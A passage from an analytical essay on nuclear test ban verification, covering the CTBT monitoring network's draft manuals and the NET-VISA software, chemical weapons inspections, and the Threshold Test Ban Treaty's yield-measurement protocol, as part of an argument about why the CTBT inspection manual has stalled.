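Better instruments may even make the choice harder, because a more sensitive detector finds fainter traces of an explosion but also picks up more information unrelated to one. States still have to decide how much they will reveal to make cheating harder, and a state with many military secrets will decide differently from one with few. In 2009 the United States worried that others would abuse the levels of secrecy, but its own commentary on the Protocol says that, in exceptional cases, it may need to deny inspectors access to certain areas.

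## The monitoring network's manuals, drafted by the same working group

Working Group B also drafts the manuals for the International Monitoring System. Like the inspection manual, they remain drafts until the Conference of the States Parties approves them. But engineers have been building stations to the monitoring drafts for a quarter of a century, and governments receive data from those stations every day.

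### Short drafts, often revised

Seismic stations record waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations record sound in the ocean, and infrasound stations record sound in the air too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive dust, and some also collect radioactive gases. Each of the four technologies has its own draft manual. A fifth manual covers the International Data Centre in Vienna, which processes the data.

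The seismic manual began at about the same time as the inspection manual. The seismic manual's first revision, the UN's *Operational manual for seismological monitoring and the international exchange of seismological data* (1998), is dated 4 September 1998 and has 37 pages. The eighth revision, UN (2000), came out less than 18 months later and has 41 pages. Revisions then slowed. The tenth, CTBTO (2004), is dated 7 September 2004 and has 52 pages. Two days later, CTBTO issued a one-page correction to one table.

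The drafting continued. *The International Monitoring System* (Marty, 2017), a set of slides for a meeting of measurement experts, takes the minimum requirements for seismic stations from the fifth revision of a document with a new number. It also cites fifth revisions for hydroacoustic and infrasound stations.

These texts grew far less than the inspection drafts. The infrasound manual had 40 pages in its first draft (UN, 1998) and 37 in its eighth revision (UN, 2000). The UN's *Operational manual for hydroacoustic monitoring and the international exchange of hydroacoustic data* (1999) has 47 pages. The inspection manual's 2008 model text was longer than all three manuals together, but it also had many more techniques to cover.

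The seismologists had a long head start on the inspectors. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna of the Norwegian institute where they worked, describes a group of scientific experts that met in Geneva from 1976. The group ran three worldwide trials of exchanging and processing seismic data, in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995 to 2000. The drafters could therefore write down much of what they already did. All three authors became task leaders in Working Group B, and Ringdal stayed for 19 years. The inspectors did not have a full rehearsal until 2008, eleven years after drafting began.

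### Building stations to a draft

Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, auxiliary seismic stations, which send data on request, must meet the requirements "specified in" the seismic manual. The Secretariat uses the draft manuals as working standards, although a strict reading of the Protocol would have meant waiting for an approved manual. It counts a station as installed when the equipment is in place and testing can begin, and certifies it once it meets the technical specifications and performance criteria. If the host later renovates the station or changes its equipment in a way that significantly affects performance, the Secretariat reviews the certification.

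The first station certified, in 2000, was a Norwegian seismic array. Drafters revised the seismic manual at least once more after that, but the network kept growing. The table gives CTBTO's figures for 31 December 2025.

| Type of station | Certified | Installed, not certified | Under construction or contract under negotiation | Not started | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary seismic | 45 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 50 |
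| Auxiliary seismic | 110 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 120 |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Infrasound | 54 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 60 |
| Radionuclide | 73 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 80 |
| Total | 293 | 8 | 7 | 13 | 321 |

Ninety-one percent of the planned stations are certified. Of the 16 laboratories, 14 are certified to analyse dust but only five to analyse gases. CTBTO (2025) puts the Preparatory Commission's total funding at $3.15 billion, of which $558 million went to installing and upgrading stations. States have spent that money without an approved manual.

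The network also works. It detected all six North Korean nuclear tests, according to Ringdal and colleagues, and 134 stations picked up the last and largest, in 2017, by Marty's count. Officially, though, the data centre is still testing the network and operating it provisionally. The commissioning plan has seven phases, and in 2025 experts were still drafting the acceptance tests for the sixth.

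The requirements are as detailed as any in the inspection drafts. An infrasound station needs four sensors, three in a triangle 1 to 3 kilometres across and one in the centre. They must take at least ten readings a second, and their own noise must be far below the quietest natural background. The noise limit specifies performance rather than a sensor model, and Marty shows three models in use. In August 2009 the same working group could not agree on whether inspectors' seismometers should stand up to 5 or up to 6 kilometres apart. The infrasound rule is easier to write because engineers can study a permanent site before they build there.

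No one could yet check some of the requirements. The infrasound draft allows an error of at most 5 percent in the measured strength of a signal, but Marty reports that in 2011 there was no way to test a complete infrasound system in the field to that standard. The Secretariat then developed a four-stage procedure in which an outside laboratory tests each new model, the manufacturer tests each instrument, and staff test the whole system when they install it and again every year. In 2017 there were still no standard written procedures for the first three stages for seismic instruments, although 149 seismic stations were already certified.

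In another presentation, Marty describes upgrades meant to bring infrasound stations closer to the manual's requirements, which suggests that some fell short of them. That would be a fair reason to question the value of their certification, though the Secretariat could certify a station, improve it later and check it again. By contrast, delegates discussing the inspectors' equipment in 2009 could not agree on what certification meant.

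### NET-VISA, a new way to find events

The clearest example of the group changing how the network operates is its 2025 decision on NET-VISA, a program that works out which signals come from the same earthquake or explosion. Stations record thousands of signals, many of them noise. Software in Vienna groups them into events and estimates where and when each one happened. Analysts then correct this list by hand, a step the Secretariat calls interactive analysis. The Secretariat makes the corrected list, the Reviewed Event Bulletin, available to the signatories.

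The older program, Global Association, dates from the 1990s. It divides the Earth's surface into cells, tries combinations of signals for each cell, and then sorts out the overlaps using many settings that are hard to tune. NET-VISA starts with a signal and proposes an event that could have caused it. It compares the probability of the recorded signals with and without the event, allowing for noise and for stations that miss events. It then adjusts the event's location, time and size, reassigns signals, and repeats the calculation. If the event is still a worse explanation than noise, the program drops it.

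Suppose a proposed event should have been strong enough for ten stations to detect. If eight recorded a wave at about the right time, the event is probably real. If only two did and the other eight were working normally, the two signals are more likely to be noise. NET-VISA learns how reliable each station is from past events that analysts have checked.

NET-VISA also learns where earthquakes usually happen, so it might dismiss a secret nuclear test in a place that has none. To guard against this, the developers gave every place on Earth some probability of an event, and they checked how the program scored North Korea's 2013 test. The score, on a logarithmic scale, was 821.5, of which location contributed −12.7. The unusual location made almost no difference because many stations had recorded the test. Location would count for more with a very small explosion that only a few stations detected,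 so the program might still dismiss one.

The idea for NET-VISA came out of work with machine learning researchers in 2009. According to Le Bras, who presented the project for the Secretariat, the program was then tested on a full year of data from 2013, and experts from signatory states took part in such tests. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that NET-VISA missed 60 percent fewer events than the old program and was already a candidate to replace it.

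The Secretariat first used NET-VISA as a supplement. From January 2018, analysts worked through the old program's list and then looked at any further events NET-VISA had found. Between July 2018 and July 2019, the old program found about 70 percent of the events in the Reviewed Event Bulletin and NET-VISA found about 86 percent. NET-VISA therefore missed 55 percent fewer events, close to the earlier estimate. Its list was about 16 percent longer and contained somewhat more events that were not in the bulletin, although these made up a slightly smaller share of the list (53 percent, compared with 56 percent for the old program).

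Even so, the full switch took until 2025. *Results of a New Automatic Association System for Waveform Data Analysis* (2017) argues for caution in replacing such an important program because of the organisation's international role. *NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments* (2023) reports that NET-VISA performed better than the old program, but some of its events did not meet the existing rules for what counts as an event, and applying those rules made its results worse.

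Another problem was that NET-VISA relearned its probabilities from recent data, and errors in this training could interrupt operations. In *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues proposed using about ten years of data instead. In Shashkin's test on eight weeks of events, this raised the share of the analysts' events that NET-VISA also found from 77.0 to 78.0 percent, a small gain, so the main benefit was stability.

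Working Group B took up the switch at its 65th session, held from 25 August to 5 September 2025 according to CTBTO's *Schedule of Sessions*. Its expert group on seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data reviewed six presentations and recommended the change. CTBTO reports that Working Group B accepted the proposal. Analysts would start from the list produced by the latest version of NET-VISA, with probabilities learned over the long term, and authorised users in the signatory states would also get that list. The decision covered provisional operations, so it could be made without a Conference or a final manual.

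Sixteen years is still a long time to spend replacing one program, and NET-VISA had been running alongside the old one for eight of them. But the published reasons for caution were mostly technical, and experts could test possible solutions on real data. The delay did less harm than it might have, because analysts had been using NET-VISA's additional events since 2018.

### Hosting a station and hosting an inspection

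The two bodies of text ask very different things of a state.

| | Monitoring manuals | Inspection manual |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusiveness | Fixed instruments at known sites | A foreign team searching up to 1,000 km² |
| Host's consent | The host owns and operates the station | The state must admit the team if the Council approves |
| Use | Every day | Only in occasional exercises |
| Feedback | Tens of thousands of events a year | Reviews after each exercise |
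| Cost of a stall in drafting | Poorer data for every signatory | Less readiness, but no inspection lost before entry into force |

A seismic station mostly records what happens elsewhere, so it reveals little about its host. The United States paid for Norway's first large array because the rock there was good for recording Soviet tests. A host can still hold up a station by not building it. Of the 89 host states, 50 had signed an agreement with the Preparatory Commission on their stations by the end of 2025, and 42 of these agreements were in force. They cover maintenance, upgrades, and exemption from taxes and customs duties. CTBTO announced another agreement, with Côte d'Ivoire, in March 2026. The network can operate with gaps while negotiations continue, but an inspection cannot go ahead if the state to be inspected refuses to take part.

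The analysts' work gives the drafters constant feedback. For 2013 alone, the drafters could compare the two programs against a checked list of 42,782 events. Nothing comparable exists for inspections, where an exercise takes years to prepare and covers one site.

A state that blocked better software would itself get a worse list of events. Twenty-two states have agreements to use the network's data for tsunami warnings, so some would notice for reasons unrelated to nuclear tests. Blocking a paragraph on inspections does a government little harm today, because no one can request an inspection yet. But the two cases differ in all five respects, so comparing them is not enough to show which difference matters most.

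### Unpaid repairs and stored filters

The network also has disputes, many about money. Under the treaty, host countries pay the regular running costs of auxiliary seismic stations, which many developing countries find difficult. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped with voluntary contributions. In 2025 the Secretariat presented options for these stations and for maintaining the whole network. It also made 18 urgent purchases that year for stations that had stopped working properly or were about to. The same year, states adopted a budget for 2026 and 2027 with no increase, even for inflation.

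The dispute over used air filters is the one most like the disputes over inspections. Radionuclide stations draw air through a filter and measure the radioactivity of the dust it catches. The Secretariat has stored such filters for about twenty years, and they could be valuable for research. The EU (2026) told Working Group B's 67th session that it should be possible to return filters to their country of origin after a certain time. But states had still not agreed on rules for releasing them.

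The EU statement does not explain what the disagreement is about. One likely difficulty is that a filter holds more than the radioactive traces the station was built to measure. A laboratory with better instruments might learn something from it about a factory or reactor upwind. Also, a filter returned to its country of origin is no longer in the archive if someone wants to check an old measurement. Inspectors' soil samples raise the same kind of problem, but the monitoring stations can keep sampling the air while the states argue.

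## Two other inspection texts: chemical weapons and the 150-kiloton test limit

Inspections impose much more on a state than monitoring stations do, so other inspection rules are a fairer comparison for the manual. Both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty let foreigners take measurements at military sites. The convention's members began inspections in 1997 with about 60 questions still unresolved. The treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States and the Soviet Union needed sixteen years to agree on how to check the limit and bring the treaty into force.

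### Four years of preparation in The Hague

The convention bans chemical weapons and obliges its members to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects weapons sites and chemical plants. A Preparatory Commission of signatories, much like the test ban's commission in Vienna, worked on the details from 1993 to 1997. According to its *Final Report* (1997), the commission had 162 member states and a Working Group B for verification, which set up 20 expert groups. The commission made every decision by consensus.

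Feakes and Kenyon (2000), in *The CWC Paris Resolution*, count 23 agreements and guidelines that the founding resolution required the commission to draft. The commission had ten ready for the first conference of the convention's members to adopt. It had also raised 46 further questions, and the conference settled two of them. Kenyon had run the commission's staff and Feakes had worked for the OPCW, so neither had a reason to exaggerate how much remained undone.

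The *Final Report* lists the open questions in 63 numbered points. Some were minor, such as how to treat factories that process castor beans, the source of the poison ricin. Others were basic, such as what exactly counts as a chemical weapon.

But the commission got further than these numbers show, partly because it could pass text on without full agreement. It adopted guidelines for inspecting the plants that destroy chemical weapons, but Working Group B only "registered" the suggested guidelines for storage sites, which put them on record without committing anyone. For industrial plants, an expert group decided that its draft procedures were good enough for the staff to start writing an inspection manual, which experts would review later. In Vienna, by contrast, the states are writing the manual themselves.

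The commission also cut wording it could not agree on. It adopted common understandings on challenge inspections, which a state can demand when it suspects another of cheating, but left out four disputed sentences. It approved requirements for inspection equipment before the full list of approved equipment was settled. In 2009, by contrast, delegates in Vienna put a whole paragraph in brackets because they disagreed about how soon inspectors should leave the country.

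The chemical weapons commission agreed even on secrecy, adopting a full confidentiality policy with a system for classifying data and procedures for dealing with breaches. Its Working Group B also noted a rule that instruments must let the inspected state see what information they have collected. Software was exempt if it was stored on a read-only chip that OPCW staff had sealed and certified. A seal cannot show that the program is harmless, and neither can the checksum that the Secretariat in Vienna later suggested. Russia, which demanded the source code of the CTBT inspectors' software in 2009, was also a member of the chemical commission, but noting the rule committed it to little.

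### Starting with about 60 open questions

The convention was to enter into force 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it, whereas the CTBT needs ratification by 44 particular states. The 65th ratification came at the end of October 1996, which fixed the date of entry into force as 29 April 1997. The commission raised its authorised staff from 123 to 229, and 148 trainee inspectors started their courses in January. It finished its final report two weeks before the convention took effect.

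After that date, members had obligations whether or not the guidelines were ready. They began declaring their weapons and plants in May, and the first inspections followed in June. According to Feakes and Kenyon, the OPCW could do everything from the start, "even if only on an ad-hoc basis". The convention's verification annex already contained detailed rules. Where these left a gap, the staff often chose a method, which became the practice if governments tacitly accepted it.

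The date of entry into force made states start without full agreement more than it helped them reach one. The commission had originally planned for the convention to enter into force as early as January 1995, and it approved the guidelines for destruction plants in April 1994. Ratification took over two years longer than planned. The commission used the extra time to agree on the confidentiality policy and the papers on challenge inspections, but left about 60 questions open.

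The table shows what had happened to the questions by May 2000. It is based on figures from Feakes and Kenyon, who warn against reading too much precision into individual numbers. The first row includes organisational and financial matters as well as the 23 agreements and guidelines.

| Who raised the questions | Total | Settled by formal decision | Settled in practice | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
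| The founding resolution | 36 | 21 | 12 | 3 |
| The Preparatory Commission | 46 | 12 | 10 | 24 |

After three years of inspections, a third of the questions were still open. Some did not need an answer, because the OPCW worked well without one. Feakes and Kenyon also found that once members had experience of inspections, they could quite easily settle some questions that diplomats had spent years on.

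But starting early also led to new questions. Ten had come up by 2000, and five of them were still open. Many were about the chemical industry, largely because the United States did not declare its industry for the first three years. Other governments therefore looked more closely at how the OPCW chose which plants to inspect. Their complaint was fair, since inspectors were visiting their companies while American ones were exempt in practice. Some of the old questions took much longer to settle. Guidelines for mixtures containing small amounts of listed chemicals were on the commission's list in 1997, and members did not agree on the last of them until 2009.

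### Routine inspections and challenge inspections

Practice could only help with inspections that took place. In a routine inspection, the OPCW checks what a state has declared about its own weapons or industry. These inspections go on all year, and the OPCW planned 200 at industrial sites in 2025.

Any OPCW member that accuses another of a violation can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. It is the closest counterpart to an inspection under the CTBT, but is easier to get because it does not need a vote in favour.

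No state requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and no request has become public since.

| | Routine inspections | Challenge inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The state's own declaration | Another state's suspicion |
| Ready in April 1997 | Guidelines for destruction plants, working drafts for storage sites and industry | Standard forms, common understandings, a list of signs that a request is abusive |
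| Open in April 1997 | Guidelines for weapons production sites, several model agreements with inspected sites | Further equipment requirements, timing of notification, costs of an abusive request, contents of reports |
| Use since then | Constant | None |

The OPCW's staff have written procedures for challenge inspections and teach them to inspectors. In May 2025, 13 inspectors practised complex scenarios in Slovakia with real chemical agents. The Secretariat in Vienna prepares similarly, with its own instructions and exercises. But no government under suspicion has yet had to accept the OPCW's procedures, so nobody knows which ones such a government would dispute.

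Members have also neglected simple duties that would matter in an emergency. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 had not named the airports or other points where inspectors may enter. The OPCW did not know which radio frequencies inspectors could use in 107 member states. Another 20 had given no usable answer about visas. These gaps also affect the OPCW's other short-notice missions. Naming an airport reveals no secret, so the most likely explanation is that nobody expects a challenge inspection soon.

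States have found less confrontational ways to investigate, so incomplete procedures are probably not the main reason they avoid these inspections. The OPCW has carried out missions in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom, some at the request of the country concerned. According to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026), France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom sent Russia a joint request for clarification in March 2026. This is a milder step under the same article of the convention. Russia answered eight days later, and France wrote again in May.

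These governments held back despite their suspicions. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* accuses Russia of "habitual use of prohibited chemicals". Russia has accused Ukraine of using toxic substances, but it too chose a lighter procedure, asking the OPCW to send experts to Russia under a provision for technical assistance. Russia and the OPCW were still discussing the visit in late November 2026, according to the Russian news agency Sputnik.

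The convention therefore gives only limited reason for optimism about the CTBT. Its inspectors began work in 1997 because there was a fixed date, and routine inspections then resolved many of the questions that diplomats had left open. The CTBT has neither a fixed date nor routine inspections. Even if it entered into force tomorrow, its members might go decades without an inspection and would then have to settle the remaining questions during a crisis.

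### The dispute over measuring 150 kilotons

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty long before they agreed on how to check it. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), on 3 July 1974. It bans underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. A kiloton is the energy released by 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and the limit is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

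The two leaders set the 150-kiloton limit themselves. A Soviet negotiator recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that his delegation left the number for them to decide when they met. He had expected a limit of 100, 200 or 300 kilotons.

The treaty's article on verification has three short paragraphs. Each side may use its national technical means, must not interfere with the other's, and must consult and answer questions. In practice, each side estimated the size of the other's explosions from seismic waves that had travelled thousands of kilometres.

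Those estimates depend on the rock. The ground under Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves than the ground under Semipalatinsk, so the same explosion produces a larger seismic reading at the Soviet site. Magnitude rises by roughly three quarters of a unit when the yield, the energy released, increases tenfold. If a Soviet test registered 0.3 of a unit higher than an equal American one, an analyst who relied on experience from Nevada would overestimate its yield by a factor of about 2.5 and mistake a legal 150-kiloton test for one of about 380 kilotons.

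Seismologists can correct for this if they know the true yields of a few explosions at the site. But under the original 1974 arrangements, the two sides were to exchange such data only when they ratified the treaty. The United States wanted more confidence before ratifying, but could not get the best data until afterward.

Earlier American administrations had considered distant seismic measurement accurate enough, but Ronald Reagan's administration disagreed and from 1983 pressed for measurements at the test site itself. Seismic measurement had not become less accurate, so the new demand was at least partly political. Estimates were still uncertain, though, because nobody had calibrated the Soviet site. Some specialists thought calibration would reduce the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.3, so that a 150-kiloton explosion would be estimated at between 115 and 195 kilotons.

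### Timing the crushing of a cable

The Americans preferred a method called CORRTEX. Technicians drill a second hole close to the one that contains the bomb and lower a cable into it. They send electrical pulses down the cable, and the pulses bounce back from its far end. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable, starting at the point nearest the explosion. The pulses then bounce back from the crushed point and return sooner. Signals in such a cable travel at roughly 200,000 kilometres per second, so each metre of cable crushed brings a pulse back about ten billionths of a second earlier.

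The instruments repeat this many times within the first few thousandths of a second to record how far the shock front has travelled at each moment. A larger explosion keeps the front moving fast for longer. In the same rock, an explosion eight times as powerful produces the same shock speed at twice the distance, because the distance grows with the cube root of the yield.

This also makes the method sensitive to surveying errors. If technicians misjudge all the distances by 3 percent, their yield estimate will be off by about 9 percent. They also need samples of the rock, since a shock moves differently through granite than through soft volcanic rock. The treaty's later protocol therefore defines terms such as "core sample" and "geodetic measurements".

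CORRTEX avoids the problem of waves weakening as they cross continents, but it requires a great deal of cooperation. The other side's experts have to work at a secret test site before the explosion and put their equipment near the bomb. They also need to know in advance when and where the test will happen.

### The joint experiment of 1988

According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, senior specialists from both countries' nuclear weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. The two sides decided to set off one explosion in each country and have experts from both measure each one, so they could compare the methods. Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on the experiment at their Washington summit that December, according to a statement at the Reagan Library (1988).

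The Americans hosted the first explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviets hosted the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The treaty had gone unratified for more than thirteen years before the summit, and the second test came nine months after it.

On the day of the second explosion, Reagan said that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive, and that they "should allow the Soviet Union to accept its routine use" (Reagan Library, 1988). Nobody could have analysed the second set of measurements properly by then, so he was arguing for a method his government already wanted. The negotiators eventually allowed both on-site and seismic measurement.

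The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the success of the experiments with bringing about ratification. They helped by showing that each side could let the other's scientists into a test site. But new data also reduced the original problem. In 1989 Soviet scientists published the yields of some past explosions at Semipalatinsk. Ringdal (1989), the seismologist who later became a task leader in Vienna, used them to check estimates from Norwegian stations. Such a check would have been just as useful in 1974. It required a government willing to publish the yields, but no new explosion.

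### The protocol of 1990

The two governments then agreed on a detailed protocol. A side's rights depend on the yield that the other side says it is planning.

| Planned yield | Measurement with cables at the site | Measurement at seismic stations in the testing country | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 35 kilotons | Only under a yearly quota | No | No |
| Over 35, up to 50 kilotons | Only under a yearly quota | No | Yes |
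| Over 50, up to 150 kilotons | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the other side does not use cables |

"On-site inspection" has a narrower meaning here than in the CTBT. The visitors collect data on the conditions of an announced test, such as the surrounding rock, and check what the host has told them.

A government could try to avoid measurement by declaring a planned yield of 49 kilotons and setting off a much larger bomb. But the explosion would have to be more than three times as large as declared to exceed the 150-kiloton limit. Even rough seismic estimates would probably reveal such a difference, so the low trigger for measurement gives a useful margin for error.

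The quota applies when a country holds few large tests. If it conducts fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the other side may take cable measurements at two of its largest tests that year. From the sixth year, the other side may measure one test if none exceeds 50 kilotons. This lets the measuring side practise its methods and collect data to calibrate its seismic estimates. If the other side says it wants to measure a test of 50 kilotons or less and the host then postpones that test to the next year, the right to measure it carries over.

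Other rules stop a state from disguising the size of an explosion. Explosions within a tenth of a second of each other and inside a circle 2 kilometres across count as one test, with their yields added together. A large cavity would muffle the seismic waves, so the parties must agree on how to verify any test above 35 kilotons in a cavity of more than 20,000 cubic metres (the volume of a sphere about 34 metres across). The same applies to two tests above 35 kilotons less than two seconds apart.

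Under these last two rules, if the two sides can't agree on verification, the state planning a test may not carry it out. A state that blocks a paragraph of the CTBT manual faces no such consequence.

The protocol is at least as detailed as the CTBT's. It starts with 32 definitions, one of which names the airports where visiting experts may arrive. Unlike the CTBT's negotiators, the drafters settled the main measurement procedures in the protocol itself. A joint working group agrees on the schedule for each test with verification activities. The group has to deal with only one known explosion at one known site, which is much easier than writing rules for every possible inspection.

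The US Senate approved ratification by 98 votes to 0, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990.

### What two governments could do

The joint experiment worked because part of the dispute was factual. Scientists could test how well each method measured an explosion and how much the method disturbed the host. Technical experts could have proposed the same experiment ten years earlier, but scientists got into the test sites only because Reagan and Gorbachev wanted an agreement.

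The CTBT's drafters have a harder task for two reasons. First, the United States and the Soviet Union both carried out nuclear tests, so each had to judge every rule as both host and visitor, and demanding more access to the other's site meant granting more access to its own. In 2009 Iran argued mainly as a state that might have to host inspectors, and because the group works by consensus, an agreement between any two governments would not have overcome its objections. Second, CTBT inspectors would be looking for an explosion that the host denies, whereas the experts of 1988 measured explosions that both sides had announced.

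The Americans also never got to use the protocol on a Soviet explosion. The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test in October 1990, seven weeks before the treaty entered into force, and the new measurement rights applied only to tests held at least 200 days after entry into force.

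## Why the manual stalled

The obvious explanation for the stalled manual is consensus. Every signatory in Working Group B has to agree, so nobody can break a deadlock with one decision, as Reagan and Gorbachev could at a summit. Other explanations are possible. The drafters have no deadline, and states that expect to inspect want different rules from states that expect to be inspected. The Americans were absent for years, some of the techniques are new, and drafters have reason to wait for lessons from exercises. Governments may also care more about other things.

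All of these are true to some extent, so it helps to compare texts that share some of these conditions and not others.

| Text | Needed everyone's agreement | Pressure to finish | Foreign inspectors at military sites | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTBT inspection manual | Yes | None | Yes | Still a draft |
| CTBT monitoring manuals | Yes | Daily use of the network | No | Drafts, but in use |
| CTBT consultation guidelines | Yes | None | No | Begun in 2002, shelved in 2003 |
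| Chemical weapons guidelines | Yes | Entry into force in April 1997 | Yes | Inspections began with about 60 open questions |
| Threshold treaty protocol | Yes, of two states | Two leaders wanted ratification | Yes | Finished within three years of the 1987 summit |

The consultation guidelines cover how one state asks another to explain a suspicious event. According to Chalmers and Wingo, Working Group B started drafting them in 2002, along with forms and template letters. A year later it "ice-boxed" the work indefinitely.

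### Consensus and the missing date

Every text in the table needed unanimous agreement, but only the inspection manual and the consultation guidelines have neither been finished nor come into real use. Working Group B itself accepted new software for the monitoring network in 2025. The need for consensus lets one delegation keep a sentence in brackets, but it doesn't explain why the others have accepted this for decades when the Commission's rules let them vote after 24 hours.

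A majority can outvote Iran, Egypt or China on the manual, but the treaty cannot enter into force unless all three ratify it. Outvoting one of them would produce a manual that nobody can use yet and give that state another reason to stay out, which is probably why the manual stalled.

The lack of a deadline goes back to CTBTO's *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996), which makes the inspection manual and the five monitoring manuals due at the first session of the Conference of the States Parties. But it also sets earlier tasks for the monitoring network. At its second plenary session, the Commission had to draw up a plan for bringing the stations into service and take responsibility for trials that seismologists were already running. It also had to operate the network provisionally, as necessary, until the formal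 start. Inspections cannot run provisionally, except as exercises, because no state has to admit inspectors before the treaty is in force.

If the missing date were the main cause, drafting should speed up whenever entry into force looks closer. A little evidence supports this. In *Putting the CTBT into practice*, Coxhead and Jepsen (2009) thought the prospects for the remaining ratifications were better than in recent years, and in the same year Coxhead proposed to finish the review in eight sessions. This optimism led to a timetable, but the text was not finished. Prospects have since worsened. Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, and Bjertén (2025) reports in *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs* that Slovakia called the goal even less realistic at a conference on entry into force in September 2025.

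As with the chemical weapons rules, a fixed date would probably have forced states to decide which gaps in the manual they could accept.

### Likely inspectors and likely targets

If conflict between inspecting and inspected states is the main reason the manual stalled, the hardest disputes should concern what the inspected state stands to lose, and many do. Ichimasa's *CTBT On-Site Inspection*, an article from a Japanese research institute, counts the handling of information among the most difficult issues. He explains that inspectors under this treaty search an undeclared, suspected site, where nobody can draw a clear line in advance between relevant evidence and irrelevant secrets. He also reports that Working Group B took more than five years to finish its first reading of the manual.

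Coxhead, who led the drafting, argued that the conflict should be milder than under other treaties. He and Jepsen expected several monitoring stations, usually in different countries, to record any event that led to a request. States could then disagree about what the event was but not about whether it happened, so there would be little risk of an abusive request.

That is reasonable, but a state can fear even a search that follows a real tremor, because the inspectors may still end up outside its missile base. The data can also be ambiguous. In 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a very small nuclear explosion at Lop Nur, its former test site, in June 2020. The available monitoring data are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). If the treaty were in force, a request about such an event might have to rely heavily on American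 intelligence, the kind of evidence Iran wanted to restrict.

The conflict does not explain everything. According to a leaked American cable on the CTBTO session of August 2009, Japan joined Iran in questioning the spacing of seismic stations, and Germany shared Iran's worry about secrets in the inspection report. States also agreed on which isotopes inspectors may measure, although radiation measurements can reveal a great deal about a weapons programme. And the group shelved the consultation guidelines, even though these would not send an inspector anywhere. There was some conflict here too, since governments had disagreed since the treaty talks about whether a state must ask for an explanation before it requests an inspection, but the group was able to leave that conflict unresolved by shelving the text.

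### The American absence, new techniques and lessons from exercises

The American absence is consistent with the slow first reading, but it was probably not the main reason the manual stalled. The manual did not recover after the Americans returned in 2009, and they have now been back for 17 years, much longer than they were away. Their return improved the technical text but also reopened the compromise on confidentiality.

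New technology makes some chapters hard to finish. Nobody can write good instructions for drilling, for example, when the Secretariat has only a concept for it. But template letters for consultation and the question of how soon inspectors should leave a country involve no new technology. The same working group accepted the new monitoring software, which was much harder to understand than either.

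Waiting for exercises is a more persuasive explanation. The 2008 exercise exposed mistakes in the draft, and a manual approved in 2007 would have contained them. The drafters also had a link to the exercises. According to *Output 1.6*, part of the annual report of Australia's safeguards office (ASNO), Coxhead was still task leader in February 2022, when he chaired a session on the manual. In the same reporting year, he sat in a group of experts advising the Secretariat on future exercises.

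Delegates postponed questions about states' rights, such as whether a state may reject a change to the manual, even though the exercises could do little to answer them. This suggests that delegates were not mainly waiting for lessons from the exercises. Waiting for lessons also has no clear end point, because every exercise produces new ones.

### The network comes first

Budgets are tight in 2026, and some governments have said what they want to protect. Norway (2026) told Working Group B in March that it expected the Secretariat to do its utmost to protect the core of the verification system, meaning the monitoring network and the data centre. It wanted detection to remain the highest priority and said it was ready for "difficult prioritisations".

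The *EU Statement on the occasion of the sixty-seventh session of Working Group* (2026) followed in August, on behalf of the EU's members and twelve other countries, including Norway. It supports more efficiency in every part of the verification system while "preserving the priority character" of the network. By contrast, it says inspection work should stay fit for purpose "in a general context requiring potential savings".

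Neither statement mentions the manual, though both the European Union and Norway support inspections. The European Union describes itself and its members as among the largest funders of inspection technology, and Norway promised experts for the exercise in Namibia. Both statements were about money, and a manual costs little compared with a seismic station.

The flat budget is also far too recent to have caused a delay that began in the 1990s, but the monitoring network has long taken priority over inspections. By Coxhead and Jepsen's account, more than 80 percent of the network was already running at the end of 2009, while inspections were still at the planning stage. This order was sensible, since a state needs to detect an explosion before it can ask for an inspection. It also means that the governments most likely to push for a finished manual have usually had something more urgent to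 ask for.

The savings could do more harm indirectly, by delaying the next exercise. Exercises are the expensive part of inspection work, so they are an obvious place to cut, and a delay would leave the drafters with less evidence.

### Fearon's argument about lasting agreements

The political scientist James Fearon offers a more general reason for delay. Many scholars had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because each can punish the other for cheating. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon accepts this but points out that states must first agree on the terms. The longer they expect the terms to last, the more reason they have to hold out for better ones.

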